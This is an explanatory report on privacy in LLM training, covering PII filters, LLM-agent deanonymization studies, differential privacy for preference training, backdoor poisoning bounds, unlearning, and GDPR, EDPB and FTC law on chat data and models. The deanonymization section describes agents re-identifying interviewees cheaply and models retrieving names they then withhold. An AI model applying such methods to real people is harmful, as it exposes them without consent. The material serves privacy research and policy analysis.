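Even at 98%, a filter leaves a lot of personal data in a large dataset. If a conversation contains five identifiers and the filter has a 98% chance of catching each, about one such conversation in ten keeps at least one identifier. At 80%, about two in three do. Fine-tuning the filter on a tenth of the medical and legal training examples raised its score on that kind of text from 80% to 96%, so a hospital would do better to fine-tune the filter than to use it unchanged.

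The results without clues fit the warning Constantin mentions, that the filter may remove too little when context is limited. Its errors also affect some people more than others. OpenAI says the model may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, and in one test the share it found ranged from 93% in Portuguese to 80% in Hausa.

A perfect filter for these eight categories would still leave in a person's illness, job and opinions. OpenAI says it often preserves such context on purpose, and without it the text would be of little use for training. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has had early-onset Parkinson's disease for two years and asks about changing medication. The message contains no name, but a colleague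 might recognize who wrote it.

### Identifying people without their names

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. Li used widely available AI models with web search to link six of these interviews to specific publications, at a cost of less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee.

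Li checked the matches by hand and rejected a seventh because the project the scientist described was probably still under review. The model had found earlier papers with largely the same authors, so the interview may become identifiable once the new work is published.

Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for a different group, the general workforce, included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them.

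Larger studies followed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested deanonymization on the scientists' interviews and on the profiles of users of the technology forum Hacker News. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews, then created 822 synthetic ones based on public information about real people so they could check every answer. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to Netflix film ratings and AOL search histories, two older releases of supposedly anonymous data.

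| Study | Records | Identified | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews | 6 linked to specific works | No confirmed identities to check against |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews | 9 | No confirmed identities; 2 further matches contradicted the interviews |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 | All had publicly linked their accounts to their real names |
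| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 43 | No confirmed identities |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47–48% with the best models | All were based on people with public web pages |
| Ko and colleagues | Netflix users, two ratings known | 79.2% | The right record was always among the 1,000 candidates |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | 10 | The researchers chose histories with recurring personal clues |

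The share of people identified depends heavily on how much information about them is already public. Wen and Li confirmed matches for only 3.4% of Anthropic's interviews, most of which were with ordinary workers, but the best models named almost half of the people behind the synthetic interviews. Neither figure shows what share of users could be identified from a set of chatbot conversations, because some users mention published work, such as a thesis, while others mention only private details, such as a rash.

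In the Netflix test, Ko and colleagues gave an AI agent two of a person's film ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 users. GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for a method that specialists designed for this task in 2008. A looser setting for dates raised the older method's success rate to 60.2%. Another model, Claude 4.5, succeeded in only 53.3% of cases. With eight ratings, both models and the older method succeeded at least 97% of the time. The models' main advantage is that they needed only general instructions, not the expertise that the older method required.

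Wrong matches can also do harm. Lermen and colleagues' agent named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users, or about 7%. They argue that ordinary users would be harder to identify but that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. If so, and if the agent correctly identified only 7% of ordinary users, about half of the names it gave would be wrong.

Heavier redaction offers limited protection. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, organisations and places in a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but it makes the data less reliable. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it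 during its search.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy doesn't depend on finding the identifying details in a text. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results S:

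P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a result in S. S could be all the models that give Maria's diagnosis when someone asks about her. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can raise the probability of such a result. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference, so the model can learn nothing from it.

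δ (delta) allows a small probability that the limit fails. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure could publish each record in full with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, which would probably expose some people's records.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the guarantee in terms of what an attacker can learn. When δ is zero, seeing the model can change the odds that the attacker assigns to a secret by a factor of at most e^ε. If the attacker initially gave the secret a 50% chance of being true, that estimate can rise to at most 73% when ε is 1 and 88% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which rules out very little.

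The guarantee doesn't cover everything a model might reveal about Maria. If thousands of other patients' notes teach the model that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for multiple sclerosis, anyone who knows she takes it can infer her diagnosis, whether or not her own note was in the data. Her illness may also appear in several records, such as a doctor's notes and a friend's chat, and limiting the influence of each record does not necessarily hide a fact they share.

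For this reason, it matters whether a developer protects one record or one person. Under the stronger definition, which protects a person, D and D′ differ by everything that person contributed. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback needs the stronger definition because an annotator usually supplies many labels. However, this definition protects contributors, and Maria gave the chatbot nothing herself, so it covers her only through the people who wrote about her.

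### Reversing some labels at random

The simplest private method applies to preference labels. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. Before the developer receives the label, software reverses it with a probability given in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025):

P(reversed) = 1 / (e^ε + 1)

When ε is 1, the probability that a label is flipped is 1 / 3.718, or about 27%. The developer receives "A" with 73% probability if the annotator preferred A and 27% probability if the annotator preferred B. The first probability is about 2.7 times the second, the factor of e that the definition allows. Any annotator can plausibly deny having given the recorded label.

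The developer can still learn what annotators think as a group. If 60% of them prefer A, about 54.6% of the labels it receives will favour A. Knowing the reversal rate, it can recover the true share:

(0.546 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.60

The estimate is reliable only with many labels, because the random reversals add noise.

Protecting a person rather than a label makes this method much worse. To hide all of somebody's m labels, the software has to use ε/m for each one. Zhang and colleagues' experiments included annotators with 50 labels each, which would require these rates:

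| ε | Reversed to protect one label | Reversed to protect a person with 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 27% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 48.5% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 46% |

At a 50% reversal rate, the labels would carry no information. Reversing labels also leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged, so it would protect an annotator's political views but not the tenant whose letter the annotator was reading.

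### Adding noise during training

To protect the text too, developers usually change how the model learns from each example. Ordinary training moves the parameters according to the average of the examples' gradients. Private gradient training, also called DP-SGD, shortens any gradient that is longer than a chosen limit C and then adds random noise in proportion to C:

private gradient = (1/n) × [ Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise ]

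Here n is the number of examples in the batch, g_i is the gradient of example i, and ‖g_i‖ is its length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. No example can contribute a gradient longer than C, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was included. Every training step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run to calculate the final ε.

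*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that developers impose the limit C instead of deriving a tight limit on one record's true effect. It adds that the noise protects against someone who has the model's parameters, whereas users of a deployed chatbot see only its outputs. A company that never publishes its parameters may therefore give up more model quality than it needs to.

### What privacy costs in quality

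*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same data mixture as Gemma 2. Google called it the largest open model trained this way. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used about 518,000 sequences in each training step because larger batches make the noise smaller relative to the training signal.

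Google tried to extract roughly a million training samples from its differentially private model and detected no memorization, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. But the private model was only about as capable as GPT-2, which is several years older. The comparison model in the table, Gemma 3 1B, also has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole difference between the two. The rows for Jiang and colleagues show how often a 3-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) favoured the answer people preferred.

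| Test | What privacy protects | ε | Private | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VaultGemma*, easy science questions | One sequence | 2 | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| *VaultGemma*, general trivia | One sequence | 2 | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, private gradients | A whole preference pair | 16 | 55% | 64.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | One label | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | One label | 0.5 | 59.4% | 64.8% |

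The values of ε in different rows are not directly comparable, because the guarantees they measure protect different things. A long document in VaultGemma's training data could span many sequences, and Google sometimes included the same document up to seven times, so the privacy guarantee is weaker for a whole document than for one sequence.

Private gradients worked badly for preference training, even with an ε of 16, which is a very weak guarantee. They also took six times as long as ordinary DPO. Jiang and colleagues' own method, PrivDPO, does much better because it hides only the label. As in a log-linear model, reversing a label moves the DPO gradient along a single line. In a neural network, Jiang and colleagues show, that line depends on the text and the current parameters but not on the label:

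honest gradient − reversed gradient = −β × (∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x))

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. PrivDPO therefore needs randomness only along this line, while DP-SGD adds it in billions of directions. When ε is 1 and the model is still identical to the reference, the update from a pair is 2.16 times its normal size, in the normal direction with a probability of 73% and in the opposite direction with a probability of 27%. The multiples for the two directions change as the model learns, but the average update always equals the normal one.

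At an ε of 0.5, PrivDPO also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, which favoured the preferred answer in 65.2% of test pairs. The developer can use each label only once, because a second pass through the data doubles ε. The developer also can't first fine-tune the model on the preferred answers alone, because that would reveal the labels, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on both answers in each pair equally.

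With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer can apply the noise to the reward model alone. Cho and Sun protect the prompt, both answers and the label at this stage, then use the private reward model to choose among answers from an existing chatbot. Further processing of a private result, such as this selection step, cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, provided that nobody goes back to the original data. A developer who reused the private prompts in the final stage of RLHF would break that condition.

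In Cho and Sun's simulations with an ε of 1 and 1,000 preference pairs, their method closed 57% of the gap between the starting model and the best possible one when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong. Under the same conditions, private DPO made the model considerably worse than before training. With a weaker penalty, the two methods' results were much closer. Cho and Sun also report better results than other private methods on Anthropic's preference data, using a chatbot with 2 billion parameters. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) takes the more conventional approach of adding noise to a standard training algorithm, for both RLHF and DPO.

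Protecting all of an annotator's labels together reduces model quality more than protecting each label separately. In reward model training, Zhang and colleagues averaged each annotator's gradients, combined these averages across annotators and added noise to the result. They simulated 1,800 annotators who gave 50 labels each. With an ε of 8, the resulting chatbot's summaries won 63% of comparisons with summaries by the same model before preference training. With an ε of 3, they won only 39%, so preference training had made the summaries worse. Like PrivDPO, this method protects only the labels.

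### The same limit applied to poisoning

Differential privacy limits the effect one record can have on the trained model, as well as what the model can reveal about that record. In the definition, let S be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. If δ is zero, an attacker who changes one record can increase the probability that training produces such a model by a factor of at most e^ε.

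An attacker who changes k records can multiply that factor k times. Changing the first record allows a factor of e^ε, changing the second allows another, and so on:

P(backdoor with k changed records) ≤ e^(kε) × P(backdoor with clean data)

Suppose that training on clean data would produce the backdoor by accident once in a million runs:

| Changed records | Highest probability when ε = 1 | Highest probability when ε = 0.01 |
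|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 1.01 in a million |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 14 | No limit | 1.2 in a million |
| 250 | No limit | 12 in a million |

When ε is 1, the guarantee is useless against 14 changed records because the formula gives a probability above 100%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor during pretraining. An ε of 0.01 would give a useful limit against that many, but it would require far more noise than in the experiments above, where even an ε of 0.5 reduced quality. A positive δ weakens the limit further.

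These are worst-case limits, so an attack can fail even where the formula allows it to succeed. Shortening long gradients, for instance, reduces the influence of any unusual example. There is less reason to expect attacks to fail against PrivDPO, which leaves the average update unchanged, so the effects of many coordinated false labels add up while the random noise tends to cancel out. Its guarantee also covers only reversed labels, but an annotator who plants a trigger changes the prompt too.

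If the guarantee covers whole people, k is the number of people rather than records, so one annotator with 1,000 bad labels counts once. A person with 50 accounts still counts 50 times unless the supplier discovers that the accounts belong to the same person.

### Synthetic data, deletion and withheld details

A developer can also replace private records with synthetic ones. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes a method in which a developer trains a teacher model with private gradients, uses it to generate new text, and trains a student model on that text with no further noise. The teacher's privacy guarantee carries over to the student, for the same reason that a private reward model protects the chatbot in Cho and Sun's method. Synthetic text from a model trained without differential privacy has no such guarantee, because the model may copy records it has memorized.

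Private synthetic data has a particular drawback for medicine. A teacher with a strong privacy guarantee cannot reliably reproduce a detail that appears in only one record. This protects the patient, but if only one note describes a rare reaction to a drug, the student will probably never learn about it. *DP-OPD* skips the synthetic text and adds noise directly to the student's training. Its tests used an ε of 2 and a student with only 82 million parameters.

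Deleting a person's record from a dataset doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already been trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would, but repeating a long training run for every deletion request is impractical. Machine unlearning methods use less computation by adjusting the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. The developer then has to show that the adjustment worked, which is hard because a failed attempt to extract the record doesn't prove that a better attack would fail too.

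*VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning is no substitute for deletion because it does not erase what the model memorized during pretraining. A company could truthfully say it had fine-tuned a chatbot privately even though the chatbot still revealed pretraining data. Training with differential privacy from the start makes deletion less urgent because, if the privacy parameter ε is small, training without any one record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model.

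A developer could instead train the model not to disclose private information it has learned. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) created preference pairs involving 100 invented private identifiers, where the preferred answer withheld the identifier and the rejected answer disclosed it. They added 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs to 1,000 ordinary ones and trained small models with DPO.

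Yang and colleagues then tested a model with 2 billion parameters using a version of PREMIA, the attack that tests whether a preference pair was in the training data. The attack's AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing, fell from 0.80 to about 0.6. The improvement varied across types of data, and they stress that the method offers no formal guarantee. Adding more privacy pairs also made a smaller model slightly worse at recognising harmless answers.

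The models also became less likely to complete the invented identifiers. But the comparison model had never seen those identifiers, so the test shows only that training can make a model avoid a particular string, not that it can remove one the model has already memorized. To use the method on real secrets, the developer would also have to write each secret into a rejected answer, putting it in another training file that annotators or intruders might read.

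## How data protection law treats training data and trained models

Suppose Maria and the friend who asked ChatGPT about her multiple sclerosis both live in the EU, and he clicked thumbs up on the advice. The GDPR then limits what OpenAI may do with the conversation. It clearly covers the stored chat, but European regulators disagree about whether it also covers a model trained on that chat.

### One rated chat under the GDPR

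The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. The chat relates to the man because OpenAI can connect it to his account. It relates to Maria if he named her, or if details of her job, children and illness would let somebody work out who she is. Because the standard depends on cost and technology, redacted text that was once anonymous may become personal data as re-identification gets cheaper.

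Maria's diagnosis has extra protection because a company may not process health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, draws attention to a strict 2023 court ruling. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban. Taken literally, this would make it very hard to train on users' chats, because any large collection mentions somebody's illness.

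The main responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a personal ChatGPT account, that is OpenAI. A feedback supplier that only follows OpenAI's instructions is a processor. It must keep the chats secure, but OpenAI is still responsible to the people in them. A supplier that used the chats for its own purposes would become a controller too. The man has no such duties, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

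A controller also needs a legal basis. For training, the realistic options are consent and legitimate interest, and the EDPB says neither ranks above the other. To rely on legitimate interest, a controller must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, which can include developing a chatbot. It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive alternative. The interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh the controller's interest.

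OpenAI could probably show this need more easily for automated training than for human review, because volunteers could supply enough chats for review. When regulators weigh the two sides' interests, the EDPB wants them to consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on their relationship with the company. The man has an account and a training setting, and Maria has neither.

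When OpenAI collects the chat, it must tell the man why it wants the data and what kinds of recipients will get it. A company that obtains someone's data from another person must normally also inform the person the data is about. OpenAI may have no way to reach Maria, and a message would reveal that her friend had discussed her illness. The GDPR makes an exception when informing people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but the EDPB insists that companies use it only when they fully meet its conditions.

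Both can ask OpenAI to erase the stored chat. If OpenAI relies on legitimate interest to use the chat, they can also object, and OpenAI must then stop using it unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But a company that can no longer tell whose record is whose may refuse an erasure request until the person provides details that identify the record. Maria probably could not provide them.

### Redacted chats and *EDPS v SRB*

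OpenAI removes usernames and tries to remove other personal details before contractors read a chat. In September 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on whether an organisation must tell people about a recipient of their data who may be unable to identify them.

The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which means that additional information is needed to identify who wrote them. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled its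 decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU overturned the lower court's judgment. A personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, according to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). By that reasoning, the man's thumbs-up is probably personal data about him, and an annotator's written criticism is personal data about the annotator, at least for a company that knows who gave the feedback.

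The court accepted that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to identify their authors. But the SRB still had to inform the authors, because that duty arises when the data is collected and depends on whether the collecting organisation can identify them.

Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI's duty to inform users does not depend on whether a contractor can identify who wrote a chat. This seems right, although the ruling does not settle whether OpenAI's help page gives clear enough notice. The case also concerned people who had submitted their own comments, so it is a weaker guide to what OpenAI owes Maria.

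*EDPS v SRB* (2025) interprets a regulation for EU institutions that is separate from the GDPR. But that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so the ruling also matters for companies, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. The dispute is not over, because the Court of Justice of the EU sent the case back to the lower court, according to the court's official notice.

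A feedback supplier would find it hard to argue that Project Lily's redacted chats are not personal data in its hands, because the project's reviewers sometimes see where a user may live and the filter misses some personal details.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Erasing the stored chat does little to protect Maria if a model trained on it can still reveal her diagnosis. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, took the position that a language model contains no personal data.

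The HmbBfDI's argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", converts them to numbers and learns which tend to follow which in a given context. It does not store the full name anywhere. The HmbBfDI contrasts this with items that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each of these identifies a particular person, whereas the link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in the German language. The HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the complete training data from a model.

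The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training data, but doubted that this changed the legal position. A model can produce a true statement about someone by chance. Deliberate extraction takes expertise, and checking the results requires training data that companies rarely publish. The HmbBfDI pointed out that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on their attack covered the queries, but not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The Court of Justice disregards means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the HmbBfDI thought these attacks might meet both conditions.

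Five months later, in response to questions from the Irish regulator, the EDPB declined to treat all models as anonymous. It reasoned that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

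Regulators have to apply this test to each model separately. They may demand more of a public chatbot than of a model that only a company's employees can use. The developer must supply the evidence, for example how it filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy and how well the model resisted known attacks. The two positions have different consequences:

| Question | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
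| Is the model personal data? | No | It depends on the model |
| Can Maria demand erasure? | From the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model | Possibly from the model too, if it contains her data |
| Can another company use a model whose developer trained it unlawfully? | Yes; only the developer is responsible for the violation | Yes, if the model is anonymous; otherwise the company must check how the developer trained it |

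Both accept that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' notes therefore needs a legal basis even if Hamburg is right about the resulting model.

Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information word for word from their training data. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends on who can prompt it and see its output. The court later said in *SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, which gives this approach some support, although the case did not involve AI models.

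### How the extraction evidence affects the dispute

The experiments described earlier undermine the argument about tokens. A word processor also stores a letter as numbers that stand for small pieces of text, yet the letter is still personal data. The important question is whether the model can put the pieces back together. When given the details from an appointment reminder, Ronaghi and colleagues' medical model copied long passages from patients' own records in almost all of the notes it wrote. The model had therefore kept more than general patterns of language.

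The argument about effort is stronger, because strangers would often struggle to verify what they had extracted. But a relative who already has the appointment reminder needs much less expertise. The means available to the controller also count under the case law as the HmbBfDI itself describes it, and a developer can check outputs against its own training data.

The HmbBfDI is probably right about most individual records, since OLMo 2 32B, for example, reproduced very few of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on. However, a low rate alone would not satisfy the EDPB, because its test protects every person in the data. A single phone number that someone could readily extract would mean the model was not anonymous. But text that would take 10²¹ attempts to recover probably wouldn't count, because nobody is reasonably likely to make that many.

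A developer can't meet the EDPB's standard for anonymity just by running attacks that fail, because, as the EDPB notes, such tests show resistance only to the attacks tried. Differential privacy can limit what unknown attacks reveal, but so far only with a large loss of capability. Few commercial chatbots are therefore likely to qualify as anonymous under the EDPB's opinion. The opinion is guidance for regulators, however, and courts could take a different view.

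### Italy's annulled fine

Italy's case against OpenAI might have tested some of these rules. On November 2, 2024, the Italian regulator fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The regulator found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it started training on personal data. Constantin attributes €9 million of the fine to this failure. The regulator also objected to the company's privacy policy, its lack of age checks and its failure to notify the regulator of a March 2023 data breach.

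On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, annulled the whole order, including the fine, because the Italian regulator had no jurisdiction to issue it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way.

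The Italian regulator argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which any case without a final decision passes to the new lead regulator. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026).

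According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled order had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI. More than three years after Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT, the dispute has therefore produced no lasting decision on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may settle some of these questions before the regulators do. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

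The most important change for AI developers is a new Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the member states had opposed such a rule in April.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much the article would change. noyb calls it "digital expropriation" and says that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who have never been their customers. It adds that the safeguards in the text already apply. Cornelißen reads the article as confirming a legal basis that many developers already use, and says that developers would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. White reports in *EU member states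 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Ireland, which led the talks, argues that the package as a whole will reduce costs and encourage innovation. If noyb is right, Maria's lack of a relationship with OpenAI would matter much less than it does now.

The Council's text would also relax the strict rule on sensitive data. Health information could remain in training data if the company had collected it only incidentally. A company that found such information would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer that collects millions of chats knows that some will mention illnesses, so lawyers could argue about whether Maria's diagnosis was collected incidentally. The GDPR does not count a processor as a third party, so the rule against sharing with third parties might not keep the diagnosis from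 a supplier's annotators.

The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected, and the Council kept the existing wording but proposed a separate article under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify anyone. A supplier working on a developer's behalf would still have to follow the GDPR, but a company that bought a pseudonymised dataset for its own use might not. AI models can cheaply identify people from their writing, so buyers could easily overestimate how anonymous the data is.

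The Council's text would also relax the rules on reporting breaches. Companies must currently tell the regulator within 72 hours about any breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the proposal, they would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk. A theft of face scans and identity documents from a feedback supplier would presumably still have to be reported.

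Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. But Germany objected mainly to the rules on cookies and trade secrets and to the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and can only then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Its political groups were still far from agreement in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). On November 19, a coalition that includes the French human rights group LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

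### Broken promises and deleted models in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If Maria's friend lived in the United States, the FTC would therefore focus more on what OpenAI had led him to believe than on the company's legal basis.

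If he had switched off training before he clicked thumbs up, OpenAI could point to its help page, where it says it may still train on a conversation if the user rates an answer. The FTC could reply that a reasonable user would expect the setting to cover every chat. Maria's position is weaker because OpenAI promised her nothing. The FTC would probably have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

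The FTC has required companies to delete models as well as data. It accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos it had promised to delete. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children.

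The dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB doesn't affect these orders. The FTC didn't have to prove that anyone could extract a photo or a child's record from a model, only that the company had built the model with data it should not have used. But a large chatbot costs far more to replace than a photo app's facial recognition model, so the settlements are a limited guide to what the FTC would demand from OpenAI or Anthropic.

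The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The subpoenas do not establish that either company misled anyone about training data.

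### Selling the chats of a bankrupt company

A company's privacy promises are harder to enforce once it runs out of money. Character.AI, whose users confide in chatbots that play companions and fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that the attorneys general of 42 states objected to a sale of users' chats.

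US bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with a court's approval after an independent ombudsman has been appointed. The protection is much weaker when the policy already allows a transfer to a new owner, as many do.

In early December, a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will continue and the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Withholding those records protects young users from a new owner who might read their chats or train on them, but it would not remove anything the company's existing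 models had already memorized from those chats.
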